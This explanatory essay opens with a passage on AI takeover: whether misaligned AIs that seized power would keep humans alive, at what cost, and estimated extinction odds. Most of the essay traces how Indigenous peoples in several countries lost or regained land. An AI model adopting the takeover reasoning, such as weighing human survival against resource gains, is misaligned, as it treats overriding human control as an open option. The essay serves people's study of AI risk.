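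In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The loss from the delay could still be much larger than the loss from leaving Earth its sunlight.

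A 2025 online debate considered whether an AI would dismantle the Sun rather than only collect its light. Supporters argued that the Sun holds nearly all the matter within four light-years, and that an advanced AI would turn at least half of it into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. Sceptics replied that lifting the Sun's matter out of its gravity would take about 20 million years' worth of its present output, although heat already inside the Sun could supply half. Finishing in 10,000 years would therefore require power on the order of a thousand Suns, which makes rapid dismantling much harder but doesn't rule out a slower process.

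Some participants thought people would never vote to give up the Sun, since many would want to go on living under the real one. Others suggested replacing the Sun with an artificial light that used less than a billionth of its output. Residents might notice little difference in the daylight, but they would then depend on whoever ran the lamp.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He argues that with so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would probably decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*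 suggests that training on human writing might give AI systems a similar level of concern for humanity. People would probably not let an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources.

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubts that actual humans would benefit. People who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and could change nature deeply by doing so. An AI might similarly improve humans until it had replaced them with something it preferred. This is a strong objection to relying on a vague fondness for humans. It is weaker if the AI respects what existing people want, because most would refuse to be replaced. But Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly in the right way is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

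Greenblatt describes several ways an AI that genuinely cares about humans could still fail to protect them. It might be so impatient that a month's delay matters more to it than human lives. Several AIs might be racing for resources, and any that stopped to protect humans would lose a large share to the others. An AI might also never get around to protecting humans, just as human organizations often neglect small priorities. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover, because a delay of a few days could make one side lose the war even if it barely affected machine society as a whole.

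If AIs with aims their developers never intended took power, Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. Including deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, he estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He calls the subject very speculative. One reader who found his reasoning sensible put the chance of even slight concern for humans at no more than 10 to 15%, and no available evidence can settle the disagreement.

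An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them because it was unsure whom it would meet later. Another civilization might judge it by how it had treated weaker neighbours, or might offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. Critics answer that other powerful minds may see humans as too weak to bargain with, and so may not take the AI's treatment of them as evidence of how it would treat an equal. The AI's uncertainty could also fade as it explored more of space.

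An AI could keep people alive without preserving a human reserve on Earth. According to Greenblatt, leaving Earth habitable would take the most resources, keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take the least, which might be as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared just enough to save human lives could move everyone into shelters or scan their brains, and then boil the oceans.

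## How did Indigenous nations lose land that treaties had guaranteed?

The United States dealt with Indigenous nations by treaty until 1871, when Congress ended the practice but left existing treaties in force. Under a typical treaty, a tribe gave up a large area, often after a war, and kept a smaller one, which the government promised to close to its own citizens.

American courts gave tribes only a right of occupancy to this land. Tribes could live on it and use it, but the United States held the underlying title. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), Justice Edward White of the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that only the United States could interfere with that occupancy or end it. The rule protected tribes against states and private buyers. But it also meant that the United States, which had guaranteed the land, was the only party that could lawfully take it, and no outside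 party had guaranteed the land.

Some losses began with an order from Congress or the president. Others began when settlers and miners trespassed on reservations and the government failed to remove them. Even a government that sincerely promised to protect the land could fail in this way, because keeping the promise meant sending soldiers against its own citizens.

### The scale of the loss

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much land tribes had lost across the contiguous United States. Most earlier research covered a single tribe or region. The researchers used treaties, records of land cessions, court claims and tribes' own archives to work out which counties each tribe had once occupied, then compared those counties with census maps of land that federal and state governments now recognize as tribal.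 The study defines a tribe's "historical" land as its earliest documented location, which was often the land it held before its last forced move in the 19th century.

Counting shared land only once, at least one tribe had been present on about 7.0 million square kilometres. Recognized tribal land now covers about 427,000 square kilometres, a fall of 93.9%. The study's higher figure, 98.9%, adds up every tribe's territory separately, so land that five tribes shared or successively occupied counts five times. That figure measures the tribes' combined losses rather than the share of the country's land that they lost. About 42% of the tribes in the data have no recognized land. The rest hold an average of 2.6% of their former area, and half of them hold 0.4% or less.

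The comparison is rough because the historical map counts whole counties, while the modern one uses much smaller census blocks. The historical map therefore shows a tribe that occupied one corner of a county as occupying all of it. Gaps in the records have the opposite effect, because they leave out places where tribes lived. These problems hardly change the size of the loss. Even if counting whole counties had doubled the historical area, the loss would still be about 88%, rather than 93.9%.

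The remaining land also tends to be hotter and drier than the historical land, with an average of nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C) and 23% less precipitation. Average drought is slightly milder, and average wildfire hazard is about the same, although it is higher for nearly half of the tribes. Present lands are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas basins, but they are lower and flatter, which should help farming where there is enough water. Officials in the 19th century tended to send tribes to land that settlers considered less valuable, and some of the disadvantages have lasted.

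### Removal

The Indian Removal Act of 1830 authorized the president to offer eastern tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The tribes legally had to agree, but states could make it very hard for them to stay. Georgia, for example, extended its laws over the Cherokee Nation, whose territory federal treaties had guaranteed, and claimed the land for its citizens.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Supreme Court declined to hear the Cherokees' case because it did not consider the Cherokee Nation a foreign state with the right to sue there. Chief Justice John Marshall called tribes "domestic dependent nations", which recognized them as political communities but placed them under federal protection. A year later, the Court heard *Worcester v. Georgia*, an appeal by a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. It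 ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

The ruling gave the Cherokees almost everything they had asked for, but it did not save their land. Georgia ignored it, and the courts had no means of their own to enforce it. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the tribes to leave, did not make the state comply. A small Cherokee faction without authority from the nation's government then signed a treaty giving up the eastern land. The Senate ratified it over the protests of most Cherokees, and the federal government, pressed by Georgia, sent soldiers to force them west on a journey that killed thousands.

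Other tribes also ended up far from home. Farrell and colleagues estimate that a tribe's present lands are on average 239 kilometres from its historical lands, with a median of 131 kilometres. One Modoc group's land in Oklahoma is 2,565 kilometres from the tribe's former territory on the border of California and Oregon. These distances are measured directly between the two locations, so they leave out detours and repeated moves.

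### Treaties that never took effect

In California, tribes lost land they had been promised in treaties that the Senate refused to ratify. According to High Country News' *What California Owes for Native Land*, 119 tribal representatives signed 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852. The treaties promised them 19 reservations covering about 7.5 million acres, or 7.5% of the state. Without ratification, the promises had no legal force. Congress instead provided seven temporary military reservations totaling no more than 125,000 acres, less than 2% of what the negotiators had offered. Only two of these were still in use by the late 1860s.

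The senators knew the tribes had a claim. Senator John C. Frémont told them that Spanish law, which had applied in California before American rule, gave Indians fixed property rights in the land they occupied. He made this argument while sponsoring bills to transfer Indian land to the state, including one to extinguish Indian claims in the gold-mining districts. The federal negotiators who bargained with the tribes had authority to sign treaties but not to make them binding.

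### Gold in the Black Hills

The Sioux negotiated from a stronger position in 1868. They had just fought the army to keep settlers off land that an earlier treaty recognized as theirs. Richardson (2026), in *June 25, 2026*, explains that the army could not protect both the Union Pacific railroad and the Bozeman Trail, a road through Sioux country to the Montana goldfields. The government chose the railroad and abandoned the trail.

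According to the National Archives' *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)*, the treaty set aside the Great Sioux Reservation, about half of what is now South Dakota, for the tribes' "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The reservation included the Black Hills, which are sacred to the Sioux. The United States agreed that no unauthorized person would ever settle on the reservation or pass through it, and it promised to arrest white offenders and compensate their victims. In return, the Sioux gave up the right to live permanently on other land and agreed not to oppose railroads outside the reservation.

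Under Article XII, no treaty giving up any of the land held in common would be valid against the Sioux unless three quarters of the adult men signed it. The treaty also provided for three commissioners, one of them a chief or head man, to assess any damage from roads across the reservation, but it named nobody to judge whether the government had broken the treaty.

In 1874, Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led a military expedition, accompanied by miners, into the Black Hills and found gold. The Supreme Court described what followed in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). The army at first honoured the treaty, and that September General Philip Sheridan ordered his troops to use force against prospectors heading for the reservation. But he also said he would gladly support settlement of the hills if Congress ended the tribes' rights, and local newspapers published his instructions.

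In 1875 the government offered to buy the land for $6 million or rent it for $400,000 a year, but the Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million. By November, President Ulysses Grant had decided that the army should stop resisting the miners, because he believed resistance only made them keener. Officers were to keep the decision confidential. More settlers arrived, and Richardson estimates that about 20,000 came to the boomtown of Deadwood in its first year.

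In December 1875, officials told Sioux hunters outside the reservation to return by the end of January or be treated as "hostiles". The treaty allowed them to hunt there, and the winter was too severe for them to get back in time. The army went after them. In June 1876, Sioux and Cheyenne warriors destroyed Custer's detachment at the Little Bighorn, but soldiers took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, leaving them dependent on government food.

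Congress used that dependence to get the land. The treaty had guaranteed rations for only four years, until 1872, but Congress had kept paying for food. In August 1876, it refused to provide more money unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their outside hunting grounds. A new commission brought a prewritten agreement and presented it only to chiefs and leading men. About 10% of the adult men signed, far short of the required three quarters. Congress enacted the agreement anyway in February 1877, less than nine years after the treaty, taking what Plains Humanities describes as another 7 million acres.

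Miners began the invasion, but much of the blame for the loss lies with the government. An army expedition had brought back the news of gold, and the government later withdrew the soldiers who were keeping miners out. It then fought the Sioux and made food conditional on their surrendering the land. The state was too weak to control settlers for, at most, the year or so when the army was trying to stop the trespassers. The episode also resembles the commitment problem, since gold raised the value of the land shortly before the Sioux lost much of their power to defend it.

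### Division into private plots

The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, allowed the government to break up land that tribes held in common. Many of its supporters thought private farms would help Indians by making them self-supporting, and some thought an individual title would be harder to take away than a reservation.

First, officials divided a reservation into parcels of 40 to 160 acres (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and assigned them to individual tribal members. The government held each parcel in trust, normally for 25 years, and the owner could not sell it without federal approval. The remaining land became "surplus", which the government could buy from the tribe and open to settlers. When the trust ended, the owner received full title and could sell the land, but the local government could also tax it and seize it if the owner did not pay.

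The surplus could be large. Suppose a tribe of 1,000 people owned a million acres and each person received 160. They would keep 160,000 acres, and the other 84% would count as surplus, even if the tribe used all of it for hunting or grazing. A tribe that had lost many people to disease or war would lose more land, because fewer members were left to receive parcels.

On land that remained in trust, heirs usually inherited shares in a whole parcel rather than separate pieces of it. If every owner left four heirs, a 160-acre parcel would have 64 owners after three generations, each with a share equivalent to 2.5 acres, and they might struggle to agree on leasing or farming it. Sales left tribal and private land mixed in a checkerboard pattern, which made reservations harder to govern.

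Farrell and colleagues cite a common estimate that allotment took 90 million acres from tribes, equal to about 85% of all the recognized tribal land in their modern data. Congress ended the policy in 1934. Unlike the Black Hills, this land passed to settlers largely through government-organized surveys, purchases and title transfers. Opening land to settlers did not always abolish a reservation's legal boundaries, a fact that became important much later in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*.

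### Congress's power to break treaties

Allotment conflicted with treaties that required tribal consent. The 1867 Medicine Lodge treaty with the Kiowas and Comanches, which the Apaches joined, had the same three-quarters rule as the Fort Laramie treaty. In 1892, federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to divide the reservation and sell the surplus land for $2 million. A federal agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so the signatures appeared to cover 81% of them.

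Later records contradicted the agent. The Interior Department found 639 men aged 21 or over and 725 over 18, so either 71% or 63% had signed, depending on the age used. The tribes also said that interpreters had misled them about the price by promising $2.50 an acre. An estimated 2.15 million acres of the surplus were suitable for farming and grazing, so the actual price was about 93 cents an acre. The agent had stood to receive land under the original agreement, though Congress later removed that provision.

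In 1899, a Kiowa, Comanche and Apache council attended by 571 men asked Congress not to divide their reservation. They explained that the land suited cattle better than crops, and that the proposed parcels were too small for grazing. Congress approved the division in 1900 without a new vote by the tribes, though it set aside 480,000 acres as common pasture. It did so in an amendment to a bill about the Fort Hall reservation in Idaho, and the bill's title did not mention the three tribes.

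The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. The government opened the surplus land to settlers in August 1901, while his appeal was pending, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 17 months later. It held that Congress had "plenary" power over tribal affairs, meaning full authority that the courts would not review, and could therefore pass laws that broke treaties. The justices did not decide whether there were enough signatures or whether the interpreters had been dishonest, because under this ruling neither question mattered. The Court presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property, and left tribes to take any complaints to Congress.

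White gave two main reasons. First, if the three-quarters rule bound Congress, the tribes could prevent it from dividing their land even in an emergency. Second, Congress could override treaties with foreign countries by passing a later law, so he reasoned that it could do the same to treaties with tribes. The comparison is legally neat, but a foreign country can retaliate when another state breaks a treaty, whereas the Court itself described the tribes as dependent wards of the government. The three-quarters rule failed to protect the tribes' land because it was part of a treaty, which Congress could override with an ordinary act.

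### Termination

In the 1950s, Congress began ending the federal relationship with selected tribes, a policy known as termination. Its supporters said it would free Indians from government supervision and give them the same status as other citizens. Termination also ended the trust that had kept a tribe's land off the market and exempt from state taxes.

The Menominees of Wisconsin kept their forest through a tribal corporation, but they now had to pay taxes and fund local government, and eventually sold lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money. The Klamaths of Oregon lost almost their whole reservation after most members took cash for their share of its assets. Congress withdrew federal protection because the government had decided it no longer benefited the tribes, not because of an invasion of settlers.

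### The same methods in New Zealand

The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, guaranteed that Māori could keep their land for as long as they wished. During the wars of the 1860s, the colonial government confiscated large areas from tribes it considered rebels, and took land from some people who had not fought against it.

New Zealand's parliament set up a Native Land Court to convert communal Māori holdings into titles that settlers could buy. The court often put a tribe's land in the names of a few individuals, who could then sell it without the others' consent. American allotment later opened communal land to the market too, though by a different legal route. In 1877, the year the US Congress took the Black Hills, New Zealand's chief justice dismissed the Treaty of Waitangi as "a simple nullity". Britain had signed the treaty, but by then it had handed control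 of Māori affairs to the settler-dominated parliament.

### Payment without return

Until 1946, an American tribe could sue over a broken treaty only if Congress passed a special law allowing its case. The Sioux obtained one in 1920, 43 years after losing the Black Hills, but the Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942. In 1946, Congress created the Indian Claims Commission, which could award money for lost land but could not return it. High Country News reports that a separate California settlement paid about 33,000 people $150 each in 1953, after deductions for legal fees and state expenses.

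The Sioux tried again and eventually reached the Supreme Court, which had to decide in 1980 whether Congress had managed the tribe's property in 1877 or taken it. As the tribe's guardian, Congress could exchange land for something of equal value, but the Constitution required it to pay just compensation for property it took. The justices therefore asked whether Congress had honestly tried to pay the Sioux what the Black Hills were worth.

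The government pointed out that it had spent at least $43 million on rations over about the next 75 years, well over the land's value in 1877. The Court replied that Congress had not expected to spend so much, and that nobody involved had claimed at the time that the rations were a fair price for the land. It also found that the rations compensated the Sioux for no longer being able to live by hunting, not for losing the hills. Only Justice William Rehnquist dissented. The decision weakened *Lone Wolf* because judges would now examine what Congress had done instead of presuming good faith. But Congress could still take treaty land without the tribe's consent if it paid.

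The courts found that the Black Hills had been worth $17.1 million in 1877 and awarded 5% annual interest. Simple interest over 103 years brings the total to about $105 million, which matches the initial sum given in PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion*. With annual compounding, the award would have been about $2.6 billion.

The Sioux have never accepted the money. In an oral history recording reported by SDPB (2022), Mario Gonzalez, a lawyer for the Oglala Sioux, explains that accepting it could forfeit all claims to the land. The government invested the award on the tribes' behalf, but estimates of its present value vary widely. SDPB put it at $2 billion, while *Black Hills still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) mentions speculation that the interest alone exceeds $1 billion. The balance has never been public, and the Oglala have opposed disclosing it, partly because they fear disclosure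 would increase pressure on the tribes to take the payment.

Other claimants have not reached the question of compensation. In July 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit by Sioux descendants over 320,000 acres in Minnesota that an 1830 treaty had set aside for their ancestors. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit filed by Sioux descendants for federal recognition*, six of the claims had missed a six-year deadline, and the court had no power to restore the reservation. The federal government still owns much of the land in the Black Hills and could return that part without buying out private owners.

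## When have Indigenous territories held or been won back?

Since the 1970s, courts and governments have returned some land to Indigenous peoples and recognized Indigenous authority over much more. A few peoples never lost their land. These cases are the best evidence that a weaker people can keep a territory beside a stronger one, though in most of them the stronger side gave up little.

### The Creek reservation in Oklahoma

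The Muscogee (Creek) Nation recovered a reservation in 2020 because Congress had never abolished it. The United States had forced the Creeks out of Georgia and Alabama in the 1830s, promising them a "permanent home" in what is now Oklahoma. Unlike most tribes, they received full title to the land. In 1894, federal commissioners reported that the Creeks would not cede any of it under any circumstances, so Congress instead pursued allotment, which divided the land into plots for individual members. Members later sold many of these plots to outsiders. After Oklahoma became a state in 1907, it prosecuted crimes there for a century as if the reservation no longer existed.

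Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of sexual crimes on this land, argued that the state had no right to try him. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed, five to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that only Congress can end a reservation, and must do so clearly. In 1904, Congress expressly abolished the reservation lines of the Ponca and Otoe tribes, but it had passed no such law for the Creeks. Selling the plots changed who owned the land but not which government had authority over it.

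Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that Congress had closed the tribe's courts, taken away its power to tax and broken up its land, all in preparation for statehood. He added that even the Creek Nation had accepted until a few years earlier that the reservation was gone. He also warned that the Court's reasoning would restore four neighbouring reservations, bringing the total to 19 million acres and 1.8 million residents, only 10 to 15% of them Indian. Gorsuch replied that violating a law does not change it, however long the violations continue.

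The Creeks won jurisdiction rather than land. Prosecutions of Indians for crimes on the reservation, which includes most of Tulsa, moved to federal and tribal courts, but no homeowner there had to leave. The ruling also left Congress free to break its treaties with the Creeks.

Two years later, the Court weakened the right that the Creeks had waited more than a century to recover. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), it ruled that states share the power to prosecute non-Indians who commit crimes against Indians on reservations. The vote was again five to four, and the change of one justice decided it. Amy Coney Barrett, who had replaced a member of the McGirt majority, joined the McGirt dissenters. Oklahoma had a practical argument, because after McGirt some defendants had received lighter federal sentences or gone free, as the UNC School of Government notes. But Matthew Fletcher, a scholar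 of Indian law, wrote in *In 5-4 ruling, court dramatically expands the power of states* that the decision wiped away centuries of practice.

### Native title in Australia

Australian courts had no treaty to enforce, because Britain had colonized the continent as if nobody owned it. In 1982, Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people from the Murray Islands, off the coast of Queensland, sued for recognition of their land rights. Queensland's parliament tried to end the case in 1985 by cancelling any such rights retroactively and without compensation. Australia's High Court struck that law down in 1988 because it conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act. In 1992, the court ruled six to one that the Meriam people's title had survived colonization.

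The federal act served as an outside guarantor because it came from a legislature that could overrule Queensland's. But the court also held that governments had extinguished native title wherever they had granted private ownership, which excluded most cities and good farmland from claims. Claimants elsewhere had to show a continuing connection to the land under their traditional laws, a test that favours peoples whom settlers mostly left alone. The Yorta Yorta people, whose country lies in the heavily farmed Murray valley, lost their case in 2002 because the courts found that settlement had interrupted their observance of those laws.

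Native title now covers more than a third of Australia, mostly in the dry interior and the north. Many holders share the land with cattle stations. Holders can negotiate with mining companies but cannot veto a mine.

### Negotiated return in New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand's parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975, the year of a large Māori protest march over land. In 1985 it allowed the tribunal to investigate breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi going back to 1840. The tribunal can usually only recommend a remedy, so tribes negotiate settlements with the government, and parliament then enacts them. Waikato-Tainui, a group of tribes that lost about 1.2 million acres to confiscation in the 1860s, settled in 1995 for land and cash worth NZ$170 million. Ngāi Tahu, whose territory covered most of the South Island, settled for the same amount in 1998.

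These sums are small compared with the losses. The Waikato settlement returned about 1.4% of the value of what was confiscated, based on a common estimate of NZ$12 billion. The government also refuses to take land from private owners, so tribes can recover only what the state holds or what they can buy. Both tribes secured some protection against settling too early. The government agreed to pay each of them a fixed share of any amount by which the total value of all settlements exceeded NZ$1 billion in 1994 dollars, and it has made such payments since 2012.

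New Zealand's parliament can still override Māori claims. In 2003 a court ruled that Māori could seek title to parts of the foreshore and seabed, but the next year parliament passed a law that gave ownership to the Crown. Public opposition protected Māori better in 2025, when parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi. Tens of thousands of people had marched against the bill.

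A 1993 agreement with the federal government gave Canada's Inuit title to about 350,000 square kilometres, roughly 18% of what became Nunavut, with mineral rights under about a tenth of that land. They also received C$1.1 billion over 14 years. In return, they gave up their Indigenous title to the rest of the territory. Nunavut began governing itself in 1999. Any resident can vote, but Inuit make up about 85% of the population, so they control the government in practice.

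Canada's constitution protects the agreement, so it is more firmly entrenched than a New Zealand settlement. The government can override the rights in it only if it can justify this in court. Even so, the Inuit organization responsible for the agreement sued in 2006 because Canada had not carried out parts of it, and settled for C$255.5 million in 2015. The Inuit majority also depends on few outsiders wanting to move to the Arctic. A gold rush as large as the one in the Black Hills could make Inuit a minority in their own public government without breaching the agreement.

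### North Sentinel Island

The people of North Sentinel, an Indian island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal, have kept their land by attacking most outsiders who approach. Their exact number is unknown, but estimates usually fall between 50 and 200. A 1956 regulation makes the island a tribal reserve, and India bans boats from coming within five nautical miles (about 9 kilometres). Police and coast guard vessels patrol the area. Indian officials used to visit with gifts of coconuts, but they stopped in the 1990s, partly because the islanders may have no immunity to common diseases.

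The patrols do not catch everyone. In 2018, the American missionary John Allen Chau paid fishermen to take him to the island, and the islanders killed him. Police arrested the fishermen and did not try to punish the islanders. Another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed in March 2025 and left a coconut and a can of cola on the beach. He met nobody, and police arrested him two days later. Even a brief visit like his could start an epidemic.

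The island's low value makes the ban easier to keep. It has reefs instead of a harbour and no known minerals. On nearby Great Andaman, the British founded a penal colony in 1858, and disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. India's 1956 regulation also protects the Shompen, hunter-gatherers on Great Nicobar, but their island lies near the shipping route through the Strait of Malacca. In 2022, India approved a port, airport and town there that would clear about 130 square kilometres of forest, partly inside the tribal reserve.

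Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, estimated in October 2025 that the world has 196 uncontacted groups, mostly in the Amazon. It reported that logging, mining and other extractive industries threaten 96% of them, and predicted that nearly half could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies changed course. Researchers cannot interview these peoples and often know them only from aerial photographs, abandoned camps and neighbours' accounts. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, has records of 114 isolated groups in the country but has confirmed only 28. The danger is real, but because the evidence is so limited, the campaign group's ten-year figure deserves little weight.

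### Legal title in Brazil

The best measurements of what legal title adds come from Brazil. Officials identify and mark out an Indigenous territory, and the president then completes the process by decree, a step called homologation. According to the Hoover Institution, 487 territories had reached this stage and 239 had not. Once a territory has full title, outsiders need the consent of both the tribe and the federal government to exploit it.

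Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, used satellite images from 1982 to 2016 to compare land just inside and just outside each territory's border. Soil, rainfall and access to roads should be similar on both sides, so a sudden difference at the border is probably due to the border itself. They found significantly less clearing on the inside, but only after a territory had full title.

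Scientific American reports that average deforestation within fully titled territories fell from about 3% a year to 1%. Over 20 years, a 3% annual loss would leave 54% of the forest standing, while a 1% loss would leave 82%. Some of the fall may reflect Brazil's wider campaign against deforestation after 2004, so the comparison at the border is more convincing. But that comparison provides little evidence about the interior of a large territory, and it would exaggerate the benefit if loggers moved across the border.

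Other research supports the result for Brazil. *Collective Property Rights Lead to Secondary Forest Growth in the Brazilian Amazon* (Baragwanath, Shinde and Bayi, 2023) found that more forest grew back on cleared land after a territory received full title. *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* (Pacheco and Meyer, 2022) found that public land with no clear owner or purpose usually lost more forest than land under any other arrangement, perhaps because people who clear such land hope to claim it later.

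Community land titles do not always reduce deforestation. In *No aggregate deforestation reductions from rollout of community land titles in Indonesia*, Kraus, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied titles covering 2.4 million hectares and found that those meant for conservation had not reduced deforestation. The programme was still new, and its titles allowed communities only certain uses of state forest, such as farming among the trees.

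Full title did not protect the Yanomami, whose territory covers more than 9 million hectares on Brazil's border with Venezuela. President Fernando Collor formally approved the territory in 1992, just before Brazil hosted the Earth Summit, after Yanomami leaders and foreign supporters had campaigned for years to remove gold miners. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, who favoured mining on Indigenous land, an estimated 20,000 illegal miners worked there, spreading malaria and polluting rivers with mercury. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, declared a health emergency in January 2023 and sent in police and soldiers. By 2025, his government was reporting that the area being mined had fallen by more than 90%. As in the Black Hills, the number of miners depended heavily on whether the president wanted to keep them out.

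### The dispute over Brazil's cut-off date

Peoples without full title face a dispute over the "marco temporal", or time limit. Under this rule, they could claim only land they occupied or were already disputing on 5 October 1988, the day Brazil adopted its constitution. A people could therefore lose its claim because ranchers had driven it out before that date.

Brazil's Supreme Court rejected the rule in September 2023, and Congress passed it as a law within days. Lula vetoed it, but Congress overrode him by 321 votes to 137 in the lower house and 53 to 19 in the Senate, according to Band Amazonas. Agribusiness has a majority in Congress, according to Pulso SLP's *Supremo Tribunal Federal revisa casos clave sobre Amazonía y tierras indígenas*, and environmentalists increasingly regard the court as their last line of defence.

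The court struck down the cut-off date again in December 2025 but kept most of the rest of the law, according to Jovem Pan's *Fachin suspende julgamento de recursos contra decisão sobre Marco Temporal* (2026). More landowners can now claim compensation for the land itself, rather than just for buildings and crops. Occupants may also stay until the government pays them, so a people could win its claim and still have to wait to return to its land. Payment could take years, according to TNOnline's *STF retoma nesta sexta (7) julgamento de recursos*.

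The constitution required the government to finish marking out Indigenous territories by 1993. The court gave it another ten years. This time, if the government misses the deadline, it must pay the affected communities every month, according to Correio Braziliense's *Gilmar vota para manter íntegra de decisão sobre marco temporal* (2026). Indigenous organizations and left-wing parties have appealed against the concessions to landowners. The court suspended its review of the appeals in June 2026, and Brasil de Fato reported a second suspension on 14 August.

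Mining may be harder to contain. On 13 August 2026, the court gave Congress 24 months to regulate mining on Indigenous land. In the meantime, it allowed mining in the diamond-rich territory of the Cinta Larga people if they consent. Tribuna do Planalto's *STF dá 24 meses para Congresso regulamentar mineração em terras indígenas* reports that the government must also remove non-Indigenous miners within 120 days. The Cinta Larga's lawyer said the people were living on top of a fortune they could not legally use. Apib, Brazil's main Indigenous federation, opposes regulated mining altogether. Santilli (2026), a former head of Funai, supports a slower approach in *Suprema responsabilidade*. He fears that without investment and technical help, Indigenous miners would come to depend on the criminal networks that already dominate the trade.

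### Why these territories held

Low value and remoteness explain where peoples kept or regained the most land, but organized Indigenous politics better explains when they made these gains. The Arctic and the Murray Islands were no more attractive to settlers in 1892 than in 1992, yet governments recognized Indigenous rights there only after long campaigns. The Inuit negotiated for about two decades, and Mabo spent the last ten years of his life in court. The value of the land to others did much to limit the size of the gains.

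Court rulings helped most when officials obeyed them and legislators did not override them. Oklahoma complied with McGirt, whereas Georgia had ignored the Supreme Court in the 1830s. New Zealand's parliament reversed the effect of the foreshore ruling within about a year, and Brazil's Congress moved even faster to counter a ruling by its Supreme Court. Public opinion can make such reversals politically risky, as it did in New Zealand in 2025, but it is a less dependable defence for small peoples whom most voters never meet.

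North Sentinel is an exception, because its people have no lawyers or political organization and do not negotiate with India. They rely on their own hostility, a government willing to leave them alone, and an island that few outsiders want. The Yanomami have had to defend land that is in much greater demand, and full title has protected them only while Brazil's government was willing to remove the miners.

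## How did South Africa use homelands to justify dispossession?

American reservations were mostly land that tribes kept after losing the rest. White South African governments argued that Black South Africans had countries of their own in the reserves, and so had no right to vote, settle or own land in the rest of South Africa. This argument was central to apartheid, the system of racial rule that the National Party built after winning the 1948 election, but it relied on land laws passed decades earlier.

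### Land

The Natives Land Act of 1913 listed areas for Africans that covered about 7% of the country, although Africans were about two thirds of the population. Under the text in Politicsweb's *1913 Natives Land Act* (1913), Africans needed the governor-general's approval to buy or rent land outside those areas from non-Africans, and non-Africans needed it to acquire land inside them.

The Act also changed the terms on which Africans could live on white-owned farms. It banned new agreements under which they gave the farmer cash or a share of the crop, because it counted these as renting. It did not count labour as rent, so a family that could no longer farm there for itself could stay as workers. Existing tenants could renew their agreements for the time being, except in the Orange Free State.

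*'Natives' Land Act, 1913*, by Whites Writing Whiteness, places the law at the end of a long, piecemeal process of dispossession. One earlier model was the Glen Grey Act, which the Cape Colony adopted in 1894 under Prime Minister Cecil Rhodes. The act limited the size of African holdings and let only one heir inherit, so that other sons would have to work for wages while still officially belonging to a "native place".

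Africans in the Cape could vote if they met a property qualification, and the 1913 Act did not apply where it would have stopped them from qualifying. The Helen Suzman Foundation notes that the Cape, which covered about half of South Africa, remained exempt until 1936. That year, parliament removed Africans from the Cape's common voters' roll and, in a companion law, raised the limit on reserve land to about 13% of the country. In 1975, the government still owed the homelands about 1.2 million hectares of the extra land, according to South African History Online's *26 February 1970*.

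### From voters to foreigners

The National Party created political institutions in the reserves to replace Africans' rights in the central state. The Supreme Court of South Africa's *Tshwete v Minister of Home Affairs* (1987) describes the legal steps. The Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 abolished a national council that represented Africans and set up tribal, regional and territorial authorities, which drew on existing chiefs. The Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act of 1959 then divided Africans into "national units" by language and culture.

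There were eight of these units. In May 1959 a critic pointed out, in an article now on South African History Online, that the bill began by abolishing Africans' only representation in parliament, a handful of white members. According to SABC News, one of the bill's official aims was to let the new territorial authorities nominate representatives for Africans working in cities. An African who had spent 30 years in Johannesburg would therefore deal with the government through a rural authority, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away.

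In 1970, South Africa's parliament made every African in the country a citizen of a homeland. The Government Gazette's *Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act, 1970* (1970) assigned people by birthplace, residence, language, relatives, or "cultural or racial background", so a person from a city family could become a citizen of a place that nobody in the family had ever seen. People could contest which homeland officials had assigned them, with a final appeal to the minister, but they could not refuse to have one.

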